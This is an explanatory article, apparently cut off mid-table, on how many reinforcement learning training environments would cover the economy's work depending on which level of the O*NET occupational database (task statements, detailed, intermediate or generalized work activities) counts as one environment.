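# Which level of O*NET should count as one reinforcement learning environment?

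## Training environments and the four levels of O*NET

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Companies that develop large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now use it to teach their models practical work. They began with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and have since moved on to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. For most work of this kind, somebody has to build a place for the model to practise, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or an accounting system with invented invoices in it. The industry calls this a reinforcement learning environment.

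Estimating how many environments would cover the work of the economy requires a list of that work. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes work at four levels of detail, from 41 entries at the broadest to 18,838 at the finest. If each entry counts as one environment, the estimate depends on which level is used, even though all four describe the same work.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

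Barber and Denain describe the training loop in a January 2026 article for Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, after collecting answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories. The model receives a prompt with an objective, and a set of actions it may take, such as running code, clicking buttons or searching documents. It makes an attempt, and a grader scores it. The grader is usually automatic, such as a unit test (a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should) or a second language model that marks the work against a rubric. The training algorithm then uses the scored attempts to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so that strategies that scored well become more likely.

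Barber and Denain give the example of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model attempts one problem 64 times and succeeds twice, and the grader gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average score is 2/64, or about 0.03. Each success is 0.97 above the average and each failure is 0.03 below it, so the algorithm adjusts the weights strongly in favour of the two successful attempts and slightly against each of the other 62. (GRPO also divides these differences by their spread, which doesn't change their relative sizes.) If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

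Builders therefore care a lot about difficulty. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed considered a problem worth using only if a model succeeded on at least 2 to 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. Once the model solves a problem about 70% of the time, a developer might replace it with a harder one. Individual problems stop being useful as the model improves, but the simulated software around them can stay in use.

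### The environment and the training problem

A training environment is the simulated setting in which a model acts during reinforcement learning. It includes the actions the model can take and the files, software and data that respond to them. A training problem is one prompt with one grader inside that setting. The grader is the test, program or model that scores an attempt. The industry calls a training problem a "task", which can be confusing here because O*NET uses the same word for the items at its finest level, and those are a different kind of thing.

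*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning environments have developed, formally defines an environment as a triple, E = ⟨S, A, P⟩. S is the set of the simulated world's possible states, and A is the set of actions available to the model. P gives the probability P(s′|s, a) that taking action a in state s moves the world to state s′. The triple doesn't include a goal. A designer adds goals afterwards, and one environment can have any number of them.

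Barber and Denain give a clone of Excel as one example, and it fits the definition well. The states are everything the workbook can contain, the actions are clicks and keystrokes, and the transition rule P is the way the program recalculates and redraws after each action. A prompt to make a pivot table of revenue by region, with a reference solution for the grader to compare against, is one training problem. A different task in the same workbook would be another problem in the same environment, and a clone like this might support hundreds of them.

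In programming, by contrast, the setting is usually a code repository, frozen at one point in its history, with a bug to fix and tests that check the fix. Preparing such a setting takes little work, so builders commonly make a new environment for each problem. For most mathematics problems, builders don't have to prepare a setting, because the model needs no tools and just writes out an answer.

Barber and Denain report that "environment" has no standard meaning. Some people use it for a single container (a sealed package of software and files, often in Docker format) that holds one problem. Others use it for a collection of containers with many problems. An older convention in reinforcement learning counts the scoring rule and the range of starting states as part of the environment, so a "task" is just one starting state.

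What gets called an environment hardly matters to somebody training a model, but it matters a lot to somebody counting environments. A supplier with 300 problems for one spreadsheet clone has one environment if it counts clones, and 300 if it ships every problem in its own container and counts containers. That difference is of the same order as the gap between O*NET's finest and broadest levels, so a claim that a laboratory trains on thousands of environments conveys little unless the reader knows how the laboratory uses the term.

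### What O*NET is and how its levels connect

The Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration is the author of the Occupational Information Network (O*NET) database, and the National Center for O*NET Development publishes it. O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, an older government catalogue of jobs. The *ONET Supporting Statement* (2015), a filing in which the department justified its surveys, gives the purpose as collecting and spreading information about what occupations involve and require of workers. Careers websites for job seekers use the data, as do researchers. Much of the data comes from questionnaires to people who do the job and from experts on the occupation. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that such data exists for 912 of the 923 occupations that the database describes in detail.

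The lowest level of the hierarchy is the task statement, a sentence describing one piece of work. O*NET's *Task Statements* file links each statement to exactly one occupation, and an occupation has about 20 statements on average. The three levels above it are work activities, which O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Work Activities* describes as "general types of job behaviors occurring on multiple jobs". A detailed work activity (DWA) groups related task statements, often from several occupations. An intermediate work activity (IWA) groups related DWAs, and a generalized work activity (GWA) groups related IWAs.

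The newest release is 31.0, of August 2026. Its O*NET data dictionary gives these counts:

| Level | Entries in release 31.0 | Entries per entry one level up |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 18,838 | 9.0 |
| Detailed work activities (DWAs) | 2,087 | 6.3 |
| Intermediate work activities (IWAs) | 332 | 8.1 |
| Generalized work activities (GWAs) | 41 | |

Moving from the lowest level to the highest divides the count by about 9, then 6, then 8, or about 460 overall.

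From the DWAs upwards, the hierarchy is a tree. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* file links each DWA to exactly one IWA and each IWA to exactly one GWA. Each DWA's identifier includes those of its IWA and GWA. For example, the DWA "Advise others on health and safety issues" has the identifier 4.A.4.b.6.i.3, in which 4.A.4.b.6 is the GWA, i is the IWA within that GWA, and 3 is the DWA within that IWA.

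The step from task statements to DWAs is looser, because a task statement can belong to several DWAs. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file contains 24,087 links for 18,838 statements, or about 1.3 links per statement. The average DWA therefore has between 11 and 12 statements under it, although dividing the number of statements by the number of DWAs gives only 9. Adding up the statements DWA by DWA counts some of them more than once and gives a total 28% too high. A task statement can also fall under two IWAs or two GWAs, since its DWAs may lie in different parts of the tree.

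### Why published task counts differ

Studies that use O*NET report different numbers of tasks, partly because the database changes between releases. Release 27.3 has 19,265 task statements, release 29.3 has 18,796, release 30.0 has 18,797, and release 31.0 has the 18,838 shown in the table. All four counts round to the familiar figure of 19,000.

O*NET's makers look for new tasks as work changes. For release 29.3, they used artificial intelligence and expert advice to identify emerging task statements about drones for 55 occupations, according to *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. The total number of task statements fell by 469 between releases 27.3 and 29.3, so some statements were also removed.

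The choice of file makes a somewhat larger difference. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scores O*NET's tasks for how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning. It covers 17,951 task statements in 894 occupations, although the release it uses, 30.0, has 18,797. Tomei and Klein Teeselink took their statements from the Task Ratings file, which lists each one several times (with ratings for importance, relevance and frequency), and then removed the repeats. That file leaves out the 846 statements, or 4.5%, that O*NET has no ratings for. Some of them presumably belong to the 29 detailed occupations that are absent from the ratings altogether.

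Removing repeats this way still leaves some sentences in the list more than once. When the same sentence appears under two occupations, O*NET treats it as two task statements. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* does the same because identical words can describe very different work in different jobs.

An estimator shouldn't worry much about which O*NET release or file to use. That choice changes the total by a few per cent, but moving up one level, from task statements to Detailed Work Activities (DWAs), divides it by nine.

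### An accountant's task at all four levels

O*NET OnLine lists 29 task statements for Accountants and Auditors, one of the 923 occupations. One of these tasks is "Prepare, examine, or analyze accounting records, financial statements ...".

O*NET OnLine lists an occupation's task statements and activities separately, without the links between them. Singulariki, an independent website that republishes the data of release 30.3, shows those links. On its page for *Prepare, examine, or analyze accounting records, financial statements, or other financial reports*, the statement is numbered 21514. About 96% of workers call it relevant to their job, and its average importance is 4.2. It is a core task, the label O*NET gives to statements that at least 67% of workers call relevant and that average 3.0 or more for importance.

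Singulariki's *Examine financial records* links the statement to the DWA of the same name. That DWA belongs to the IWA "Examine financial activities, operations, or systems", which belongs to the GWA "Evaluating Information to Determine Compliance with Standards". O*NET OnLine defines this GWA as using information and one's own judgment to decide whether events or processes comply with laws, regulations or standards.

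The DWA already covers much more than accountancy. It has 23 task statements, twice as many as the average DWA, from 14 occupations, and only five of them are accountants' tasks. Four belong to tax examiners and revenue agents, whose work is plainly similar. Some of the others are less similar. A fundraiser researches the net worth and past donations of potential donors. A financial examiner verifies and inspects cash reserves and collateral. An appraiser of damaged cars goes through a repair estimate with the garage to agree on a price, which is at least partly a negotiation. Two sentences each occur twice, one under both fundraisers and fundraising managers and one under both credit analysts and credit clerks, so the 23 statements contain 21 different sentences.

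The IWA covers 27 occupations. Singulariki's *Examine financial activities, operations, or systems* lists its most common DWAs, including "Conduct financial or regulatory audits", "Review customer insurance information", "Examine financial records or processes" and "Examine financial records to ensure compliance with policies or regulations". An accountant would probably do much the same work under the last two as under the plain "Examine financial records", so counting one environment per DWA would create separate environments for at least some distinctions that exist mainly in the wording. The GWA is not limited to financial work, and a building inspector who checks a staircase against the fire code would fit its definition as well as the accountant does.

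The figures for the chain come from release 30.3. O*NET has since revised the DWAs and their links for 205 occupations in release 31.0, so the counts of 23 statements and 14 occupations may have changed slightly.

### The choice of a unit

The unit of an estimate is the kind of O*NET entry that gets one environment. If the unit is the task statement, each of the accountant's 29 statements gets its own environment, including the one about accounting records. If it is the detailed work activity (DWA), one environment for examining financial records has to cover the accountant, the fundraiser and the car appraiser. If it is the intermediate work activity (IWA), the environment also has to cover audits and insurance files, and if it is the generalized work activity (GWA), it has to cover the staircase as well.

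O*NET offers no guidance on which of these is right, because it was designed to describe jobs. Task statements and DWAs both describe the work that a worker does. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* defines an environment as states, actions and the rules that connect them, so an environment depends on the tools the worker uses. O*NET OnLine lists 40 accounting programs that accountants and auditors use, including QuickBooks and SAP Concur. An accountant could examine the same records in more than one of these programs, and a faithful simulation of each would be a separate environment for the same task statement. Conversely, one spreadsheet clone could hold problems for accountants, loan officers and fundraisers. The correspondence between entries and environments is therefore probably many-to-many, and any rule of one environment per entry is an approximation, whichever level it uses.

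Even a task statement can be divided further. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) quotes O*NET's definition of a task as "the smallest unit of activity with a meaningful outcome" but finds it inadequate for its own purposes. A roofer knows how to cut flashing (the metal strip that seals a joint in a roof) to the required size, but a robot may need the job as a sequence of shorter steps. The task statement is the smallest unit for a human reader, who fills in the rest from experience. A model in training may or may not be able to do the same.

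All four counts also include physical work, so they overstate the number of software environments to build. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* excludes every task that a worker cannot do mainly by digital means, because reinforcement learning environments exist in software.

The choice of unit also affects any statement about progress. Coverage is the share of entries at a chosen level that at least one environment or training problem touches. Suppose a spreadsheet clone contains a single problem, about checking a set of accounts. If we count only the accountant's chain, the clone touches one of 18,838 task statements (0.005%) and one of 41 GWAs (2.4%), and a company could correctly publish either figure.

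Which of them is closer to what the model has learned depends on transfer, meaning how much training on some work improves the model at work it was not trained on. If practice with ledgers makes a model noticeably better at reviewing tax returns and insurance files, a broad unit is a fair guide to how many environments developers need. If the practice improves little besides ledger work, a broad unit leaves most of the work without any training, and a number nearer to 18,838 begins to look reasonable.

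## One environment per task statement

Giving every task statement its own environment produces a starting estimate of 18,838 environments. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink score how feasible it would be to build an environment for each statement. They don't claim that each statement needs a separate environment, so anyone who uses their data to count environments has to add that assumption.

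### How the RL Feasibility Index works

Tomei and Klein Teeselink call their reinforcement learning (RL) measure the RL Feasibility Index. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores one task statement at a time, using the occupation's title and a rubric they developed with RL experts. Under the rubric, training starts from a capable general model and can use methods that could plausibly arrive within five years, so some of the environments that score well may be impractical to build today.

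The first step, a physical gate, removes tasks that nobody could do mainly by digital means. A task statement that fails it gets an index of 0 and no further scores, even if its results would be easy to check.

A statement that passes the gate gets a whole number from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions. The model has to write a short justification before it gives each number.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average score |
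|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Environment simulability | The setting is already digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| State observability | All the relevant information exists in structured, digital form | 5.8 |
| Task variability and knowledge breadth | Each instance of the task closely resembles the last | 4.4 |
| Sequential decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
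| Feedback density | The model gets frequent and specific signals about its performance | 5.9 |
| Tool accessibility | The model can work through code or text commands instead of a graphical interface | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | The task produces something concrete to grade | 6.6 |

The averages cover the 10,045 statements that pass the gate and have a complete set of scores. The index gives the eight dimensions equal weight and converts their average to a scale from 0 to 100:

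index = 100 × (average of the eight scores − 1) / 9

For example, a statement that scores 8 on four dimensions and 5 on the other four has an average of 6.5 and an index of about 61. The averages in the table give an index of about 52, which is also the mean index for statements that pass the gate.

Only simulability, observability and tool accessibility are mainly about the training environment itself. Verification, feedback and tangibility have more to do with the grader. Variability, which has the lowest average score of the eight dimensions, affects how many training problems an environment needs, since a model must practise on many cases if no two instances of the task are alike. A low index could therefore mean that the software is hard to copy or that experts disagree about what a good result looks like. Most of the dimensions rise and fall together, with tool accessibility the main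 exception. Tomei and Klein Teeselink find that a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the scores.

To get a figure for a whole occupation, Tomei and Klein Teeselink average its statements, weighting each by its O*NET importance rating. The weight of statement i in occupation j is

w_ij = Imp_ij / Σ_k Imp_kj

where Imp is the importance rating, from 1 to 5, and the sum runs over all the scored statements in the occupation. Suppose an occupation has two statements. The first has an importance of 4.5 and an index of 60, and the second has an importance of 3 and an index of 0, because it is physical. The weighted average is 36, compared with 30 if both counted equally. In the actual data the weighting makes almost no difference: weighted and unweighted averages correlate at 0.9995. A count of environments doesn't use the weights at all, because a minor duty adds one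 to the total just as a central duty does.

### How far the scores agree

Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Scores for individual statements correlate at 0.87 to 0.90, depending on the pair of models, and occupation averages correlate at about 0.97.

The gate matters most for a count. Any two of the models agree on it for 93.6% to 95.3% of the statements that all three scored, so they disagree on roughly 840 to 1,140 statements. These disagreements largely cancel out in the total. Gemini passes about 10,050 statements, GLM 10,130 and GPT 10,270, so anyone who needs only the total can use any of the three.

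The models may agree less about how feasible the digital tasks are. About 80% of the variation in Gemini's scores comes from the gap between the zeros and the rest, which average 52, so two models that agree on the gate will correlate strongly even if they disagree about much else. GLM also scores higher, averaging 59.6 for the statements it passes. Agreement between models doesn't show that their scores are right, since they could make the same mistakes. Tomei and Klein Teeselink checked the rubric against confirmed cases of deployment, which gives some protection against shared mistakes.

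They also compare the index with an older measure from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024) of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. One version of that measure gives half credit when the help requires extra software. Its correlation with the index is 0.912 across all occupations, but 0.379 when both measures cover only tasks that pass the gate. Much of the agreement in the full sample therefore comes from physical tasks that score low on both. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on feasibility and low on the older measure, because their work has clear outcomes and immediate feedback but involves little text. Editors and medical scientists show the opposite pattern when only their digital tasks count. So a list of tasks that language models can speed up is a poor substitute for a list of tasks that suit a training environment.

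### How filters change the count

Gemini scored 17,893 of the 17,951 statements, and 43.9% of those failed the physical gate, leaving 10,045. Other researchers who cut O*NET's list down to digital work got much smaller totals.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares tests of AI agents with the labour market and counts 5,806 task descriptions that involve computer use. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) started from 18,796 task statements and kept 2,131.

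| Filter | Statements left | Occupations left | Statements per occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (release 31.0) | 18,838 | 923 | 20.4 |
| Tomei and Klein Teeselink: O*NET has ratings for the statement | 17,951 | 894 | 20.1 |
| Tomei and Klein Teeselink: the statement passes the physical gate | 10,045 | 847 | 11.9 |
| Wang and colleagues: the task involves computer use | 5,806 | 743 | 7.8 |
| Shao and colleagues: four filters | 2,131 | 287 | 7.4 |

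The gap between 10,045 and 5,806 probably exists because the researchers were looking for different kinds of task. The physical gate removes tasks that need a body. Plenty of other work, such as counselling a client or negotiating a contract, needs neither a body nor much computer use, and a model could in principle do it through text or speech. Mental health counsellors score slightly above the median occupation on the feasibility index. A filter for computer use would remove at least some of this work.

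Shao and colleagues filtered more heavily because they were preparing to survey workers about which parts of their jobs they would like AI agents to take over. They needed tasks that agents might do and that workers would know well. They gave GPT-4o the name of each occupation and asked, "Does this job mainly involve using computers?" They then asked it whether a worker could finish each task on a computer. They also dropped statements that O*NET hadn't labelled core or supplemental, and tasks that workers do less often than about once a month.

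The question about occupations probably has the largest effect. Shao and colleagues keep nearly as many statements per occupation as Wang and colleagues, 7.4 against 7.8, but from 287 occupations instead of 743. This filter makes sense for a survey about computer work but is harder to justify in a count of environments. If GPT-4o classifies plumbing as not mainly involving computers, all of a plumber's tasks are excluded, including invoicing and ordering parts, which would be easy to simulate.

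The other two filters also have little to do with whether a task needs an environment. A task done once a year, such as closing the annual accounts, may be as hard for a model to learn as one done every day. Frequency is more useful for deciding which environments to build first. A missing label reflects a gap in O*NET's data rather than anything about the work.

Shao and colleagues report results for only 844 tasks in 104 occupations because they required at least ten respondents from each occupation. The 844 figure depends on who answered the survey, so it isn't a good estimate of how many tasks are digital.

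The physical gate is the most suitable of these filters for counting possible software environments, but it keeps digital tasks that are very hard to simulate or grade, such as much of a chief executive's work. An estimator could also require a minimum index. About a quarter of all scored statements have an index above 56.9, so a cutoff there would leave roughly 4,500 statements. Tomei and Klein Teeselink don't propose a cutoff, and any value would be somewhat arbitrary.

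The full list of task statements is 8.8 times as long as the filtered list that Shao and colleagues keep. O*NET has about nine times as many task statements as detailed work activities (DWAs), so filtering can change the count almost as much as moving up a level. A filtered count at one level therefore shouldn't be compared with an unfiltered count at another. For example, the 2,131 filtered statements and the 2,087 DWAs are close in number, but only the DWAs include work such as roofing and surgery.

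### The case for task statements: the same words can describe different work

The best reason to work at this level is that the occupation changes what a task involves. Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the example of drafting correspondence, which scores differently for a legal secretary and for a chief executive. Similarly, preparing reports means formatting tables of numbers for a statistical assistant, which suits reinforcement learning well. A chief sustainability officer preparing reports has to combine qualitative evidence with the views of interested parties, and the result is much harder to check. They therefore prompt the model to consider the stakes, expertise and autonomy that the occupation implies.

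The correspondence example illustrates the scoring rule but doesn't reproduce O*NET's wording. Of the 14 task statements O*NET lists for *Legal Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, the closest is "Draft and type office memos". But the point still holds. A legal secretary's letter often has a known recipient and a standard form, and somebody could check the names, dates and enclosures against the case file. A chief executive's letter to a large investor might require a judgment about what to reveal, and the executive may not find out for months whether that judgment was good.

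If both kinds of letter belonged to one broad unit, a developer could build an environment with only routine letters and report that it covered the unit. Readers could not tell from the coverage figure that the chief executive's letters were missing. Counting by task statement makes this mistake less likely.

Shao and colleagues give a related reason for choosing this level. They wanted complex, multi-step tasks like those people may soon hand to AI agents, rather than isolated activities such as "translate information". One of their examples is a credit analyst who studies a borrower's financial statements to decide how risky a loan would be. A builder can work out from this description, but not from "translate information", which files to supply and what the model should produce.

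However, two tasks that differ in feasibility can still share an environment. The legal secretary and the chief executive might use the same word processor and email program. If only the prompt and the standard for a good letter change, the two letters are separate training problems with different graders, and one environment can hold both. They need separate environments when the surroundings differ too. The executive's letter might depend on board papers, sales forecasts, or an investor who writes back, none of which a simulated law office would contain.

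The example is therefore a stronger argument for giving each occupation its own training problems and graders than for giving it its own environment. The feasibility scores don't measure how often the surroundings differ enough to matter, because the model judged each statement without seeing the others.

### Repeated and overlapping statements

The main objection to this level is that it counts some work several times. Near-duplicates are harder to count than exact repeats because somebody has to decide how similar two statements must be to be treated as duplicates.

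For example, O*NET's file of emerging tasks includes this statement for facilities managers: "Plan, administer, and control budgets for contracts, equipment, and supplies." O*NET's *How do they match* includes this one for chief executives: "Prepare budgets for approval, including those for funding or implementation of programs." The amounts and purposes differ, but a spreadsheet and a set of past accounts would be enough for both tasks. A rule of one environment per statement would still require two environments.

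Reports are a less clear case. According to the same page, chief executives "Prepare or present reports concerning activities, expenses, budgets, government statutes or rulings" and other matters that affect the business. In O*NET's list, human factors engineers, who fit equipment and workplaces to the people who use them, "Prepare reports or presentations summarizing results or conclusions" of their tests and investigations. Both could use the same software, but the engineer has to understand the test data and the executive has to understand the regulations. A second environment would be largely redundant if practice on one kind of report improved a model's work on the other, but if it didn't, the two statements would describe different work in similar words.

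Duplicates therefore inflate a count of simulated software more than a count of training problems. A developer with one good office simulation could add separate problems for the facilities manager, the chief executive and the engineer.

The emerging drone tasks that O*NET identified in 55 occupations raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A flight simulator built for one of these occupations could probably serve many of the others, but counting by task statement would treat each one separately.

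### Statements of very different sizes

Task statements also vary a lot in how much work they describe. The shortest O*NET statements for legal secretaries include "Schedule and make appointments" and "Receive and place telephone calls". Another begins "Prepare, proofread, or process legal documents" and lists summonses, subpoenas, complaints, appeals, motions and pretrial agreements. It combines three activities with six kinds of document, so a builder might reasonably treat it as many separate pieces of work.

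One task statement for chief executives is even broader. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* words it as "Direct, plan, or implement policies, objectives, or activities of organizations or businesses", with the aim of keeping the organization running, raising returns or improving productivity. That could describe nearly everything a chief executive does, but under the rule of one environment per statement, it gets only one environment, as does the statement about a secretary's telephone calls.

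Bundled statements make the count too low and duplicates make it too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Splitting the bundles would correct only the undercount. The errors probably also vary by occupation, since a broad statement about policy covers more varied work than one about photocopying. Counting each statement as one environment may therefore give too few environments for senior work.

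### How O*NET's lists affect the total

O*NET has about 20 task statements per occupation, so the total depends heavily on how many occupations it distinguishes. For example, it has separate entries for the managers of geothermal, hydroelectric and biomass power plants. Merging these three into one occupation with a list of average length would remove about 40 statements without changing anyone's work.

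When O*NET adopted a new occupational classification in release 25.1, it added 62 occupations and added or updated task statements for 127. At an average of about 20 statements per occupation, the 62 new occupations would have about 1,240 statements. Some of these statements presumably came from older occupations, so the net increase would have been smaller.

The number of task statements also depends on O*NET's rule for keeping them. Before release 29.0, O*NET kept a statement if at least 10% of respondents called it relevant. In release 29.0 it raised the minimum to 25%. The change affected 80 occupations with newly updated ratings, and another 466 statements in 228 other occupations. It probably explains much of the fall in the total between releases 27.3 and 29.3. Counting one environment per statement would have given several hundred fewer environments after the change than before it.

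O*NET's procedures weren't designed to make all task statements the same size. According to O*NET's summary of how its staff write and revise the statements, they rely mainly on information from the internet because it is quicker and cheaper to collect than answers to a direct survey. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how O*NET also collects suggestions from workers and occupational experts, then decides whether to add a task. This is a sensible way to keep an occupation's description up to date, but separate occupations can easily end up with overlapping tasks. For example, O*NET's emerging tasks file lists "Conduct employee safety training" as a new task for geothermal production managers and "Train employees in power plant operations" as one for hydroelectric production managers.

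Task lists also age at different rates. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) criticizes O*NET's data for infrequent updates and small survey samples. The release notes support the first criticism, showing that O*NET updated task ratings for 100 occupations in release 26.0, 80 in release 27.0, 90 in release 28.0 and 80 in release 29.0. These releases are about a year apart, so at that pace O*NET would need roughly ten years to update all 923 occupations. Much of the software used in office work could change in that time.

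Small samples can affect whether a statement stays on the list. For human factors engineers, 20 experts responded to each of O*NET's example statements, so each expert accounts for five percentage points of relevance. A task that five experts consider relevant just meets the 25% minimum. If one of those five had answered differently, the task would drop off the list, and a count of one environment per statement would fall by one.

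## One environment per detailed work activity

Counting by detailed work activity (DWA) reduces the estimate from 18,838 environments to 2,087. This should remove much of the repeated work in the longer list, but a DWA can also group tasks that only sound similar. How often this happens depends partly on how O*NET's developers drew up the list of DWAs, which they did with résumés and job advertisements in mind.

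### How O*NET's developers made the DWAs

The DWAs come from a list of skills that the state of Oregon wrote to help people identify what they could do and match it to occupations. Dietrich, Hendrickson-Larson and colleagues (2002) turned this list into a more general one for the Labor Department, as they describe in *Labor Exchange Skills Project*. The department wanted statements for its careers websites that would help applicants write résumés and employers describe vacancies. Generalized work activities (GWAs) were too broad for this, and task statements were too detailed.

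About 2,000 of the starting statements came from Oregon. Most of the other 2,400 or so came from graduate students in Illinois, who read O*NET's task lists and wrote statements for work that the Oregon list missed. Three part-time analysts, together equal to one full-time employee, then revised the combined list between October 2000 and June 2002. They wanted every statement to apply to several occupations, fit O*NET's framework, describe an important part of the work and make sense on its own. Each statement also had to be broader than a task statement but narrower than a GWA.

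The analysts seem to have judged how broad a statement was without a formal measure. On a sample editing sheet, someone marked "weigh, measure, and mix ingredients" as too broad and "cut, trim, and prepare carcasses for sale or food service" to be broadened. The analysts also flagged vague wording, statements with several verbs or objects that might cross areas of work, and statements similar enough to merge. Merging was one of the largest parts of the job. The team then met to settle the flagged cases.

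Linking the statements to occupations took longer. The analysts sorted the 974 occupations into 104 groups so that related ones would get consistent links. For each occupation, they printed the task list and wrote the number of a matching statement beside each task. They deleted links to work they considered unimportant to the job, then searched the existing statements for ones that covered the remaining tasks. If they found none, they wrote a new statement, but only if it would apply to several occupations.

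On a sample sheet for employment interviewers, the analysts kept nine of 13 existing links, deleted four and added 12. They added interviewing job applicants, and their deletions included making presentations and keeping an appointment calendar. Many interviewers presumably keep a calendar, so a missing link doesn't mean nobody in the occupation does the work.

The final checks mostly covered data processing. Staff at the National Crosswalk Service Center, which managed the database, examined a sample of new, rewritten and merged statements, compared the number of records with the number they expected, and looked for odd changes in how many occupations each statement had. These checks would reveal a lost file but not inconsistent links between similar work, which could have happened because the three analysts worked separately on the links. Dietrich and colleagues did not empirically test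 the links between the statements and O*NET's broader categories, but recommended doing so later.

The finished list had 4,900 statements, of which 2,345 applied to more than one occupation. The distributed version left out the other 2,555. This makes sense for a careers website, because a skill used in only one occupation can't help anyone move to another. A list of environments made the same way would leave out work specific to one occupation.

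According to O*NET's *Summary Report* (2003), the first DWAs in O*NET came from this project and user feedback. *O*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report* (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014) describes the later revision that produced the present system. The revision was mainly meant to update the DWAs and make them more useful for exploring careers and for human resources work. O*NET published the results in release 18.1, with new DWAs, the broader intermediate work activities (IWAs) and a separate set of DWAs for green jobs. The same release added the file that links DWAs to task statements. The distributed database of 2002 had linked its statements to occupations and to O*NET's broader categories, but not to individual tasks.

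The current wording and links therefore come from the later revision, and the 2002 rules may not describe them exactly. The purpose of DWAs has changed little, and O*NET still presents them as a common language that allows "cross-occupational matching while preserving differentiation". Someone matching a worker to a new job needs to know what the worker can do and can usually leave the new employer to teach the local software, but an environment builder has to include the software.

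### How many task statements share a DWA

Release 31.0 has 24,087 links between task statements and DWAs, an average of 11.5 statements per DWA and 1.28 DWAs per statement. These averages change little between releases. Release 30.3 had 23,850 links, and Singulariki's *What work is made of* counts 2,083 DWAs, or 11.4 statements per DWA.

For most task statements, the DWA is a category that contains the whole task, although *GPTs are GPTs* describes a DWA as an action that is part of completing a task. Statements have an average of 1.28 links to DWAs, and there are only 5,249 more links than statements. If every statement has at least one link, at least 72% have exactly one. (The paper notes that some tasks in release 27.2 had no DWA. If that is still true, the percentage would shift a little, and a count by DWA would miss those tasks.) If tasks were usually sequences of DWAs, an environment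 for each DWA would teach a model the steps separately, and something else would have to teach it to combine them.

The accountant's statement about examining accounting records is one of the exceptions. It belongs to both the DWA "Examine financial records" and the DWA "Analyze business or financial data", which falls under a different GWA. A developer with one environment per DWA would have to choose one or build for the same task twice.

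Nearly all of the reduction in environments at this level comes from occupations sharing DWAs. O*NET OnLine lists 29 task statements and 25 DWAs for accountants and auditors, so a developer covering only accountancy would build 25 environments instead of 29. The developer gets the ninefold reduction only by covering many occupations, and only if the same environment works for every occupation that shares the DWA.

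Several of the accountant's 25 DWAs also look like duplicates. Two cover examining financial records, two cover verifying accuracy, three cover analyzing financial data under slightly different names, and three cover preparing financial documents or budgets. Merging each set would leave 19 DWAs. The analysts of 2002 would probably have marked some of these sets for merging.

Predicting which of these similar DWAs a task belongs to can be hard. An accountant who reviews accounts for discrepancies is plainly checking accuracy, but O*NET puts this under "Examine financial records". Singulariki's *Verify accuracy of financial information* shows that the DWA of that name instead includes loan officers checking that loan agreements are complete and budget analysts checking estimates. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), which sorts tests of AI by the kind of work they involve, avoids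 DWAs because they are too detailed for consistent labelling. Two companies with identical environments could therefore report different coverage because their staff had chosen different DWAs for the same training problem.

### How researchers have rated DWAs

One reason to use this level is that rating 2,000 detailed work activities (DWAs) takes much less work than rating 19,000 task statements. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, collected ratings of how suitable DWAs were for machine learning. Their ratings predate today's language models and are now mainly of historical interest, but applying a DWA's rating to the tasks under it still assumes that those tasks are about equally suitable. Tomei and Klein Teeselink doubted this, as their comparison of a legal secretary's letters with a chief executive's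 shows, so they rated task statements instead.

Eloundou and colleagues scored both levels, using 19,265 tasks and 2,087 DWAs. For the DWAs in the accountant's chain, the choice of level would hardly have affected the result. Singulariki republishes their ratings for individual tasks, and all 23 statements under "Examine financial records" are rated as work that a language model could speed up if it had extra software. Singulariki's *Analyze business or financial data* shows the same rating for 25 of the 26 statements under that DWA. The exception is a data scientist's task, which a language model could speed up without extra software.

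Actual AI use varies more within a DWA. Singulariki also matches the statements to the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset on how people use AI. It finds recorded use for one of the 23 statements about examining records and eight of the 26 about analyzing data. Some of this variation may arise because conversations are hard to match to similar statements.

The uniform ratings are a poor reason to give each DWA one environment. They measure whether a model could save a worker time, which can be true of both auditing a payroll and agreeing on a repair bill with a garage. They don't show whether the two could share software, files or a grader, so an estimator has to read the statements to judge that.

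### A test with "Examine financial records"

Singulariki lists all 23 statements under this DWA in release 30.3. The last column of the table is a rough judgment of what a simulation would have to supply, which O*NET doesn't record.

| Occupation | Statements | Work described | What the simulation would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 5 | Examine accounts, accounting systems, payroll records and data on assets; reconcile differences | Files |
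| Tax examiners, collectors and revenue agents | 4 | Check deductions and accounting methods; decide how far to audit; investigate claims of inability to pay | Files, plus court records for the claims |
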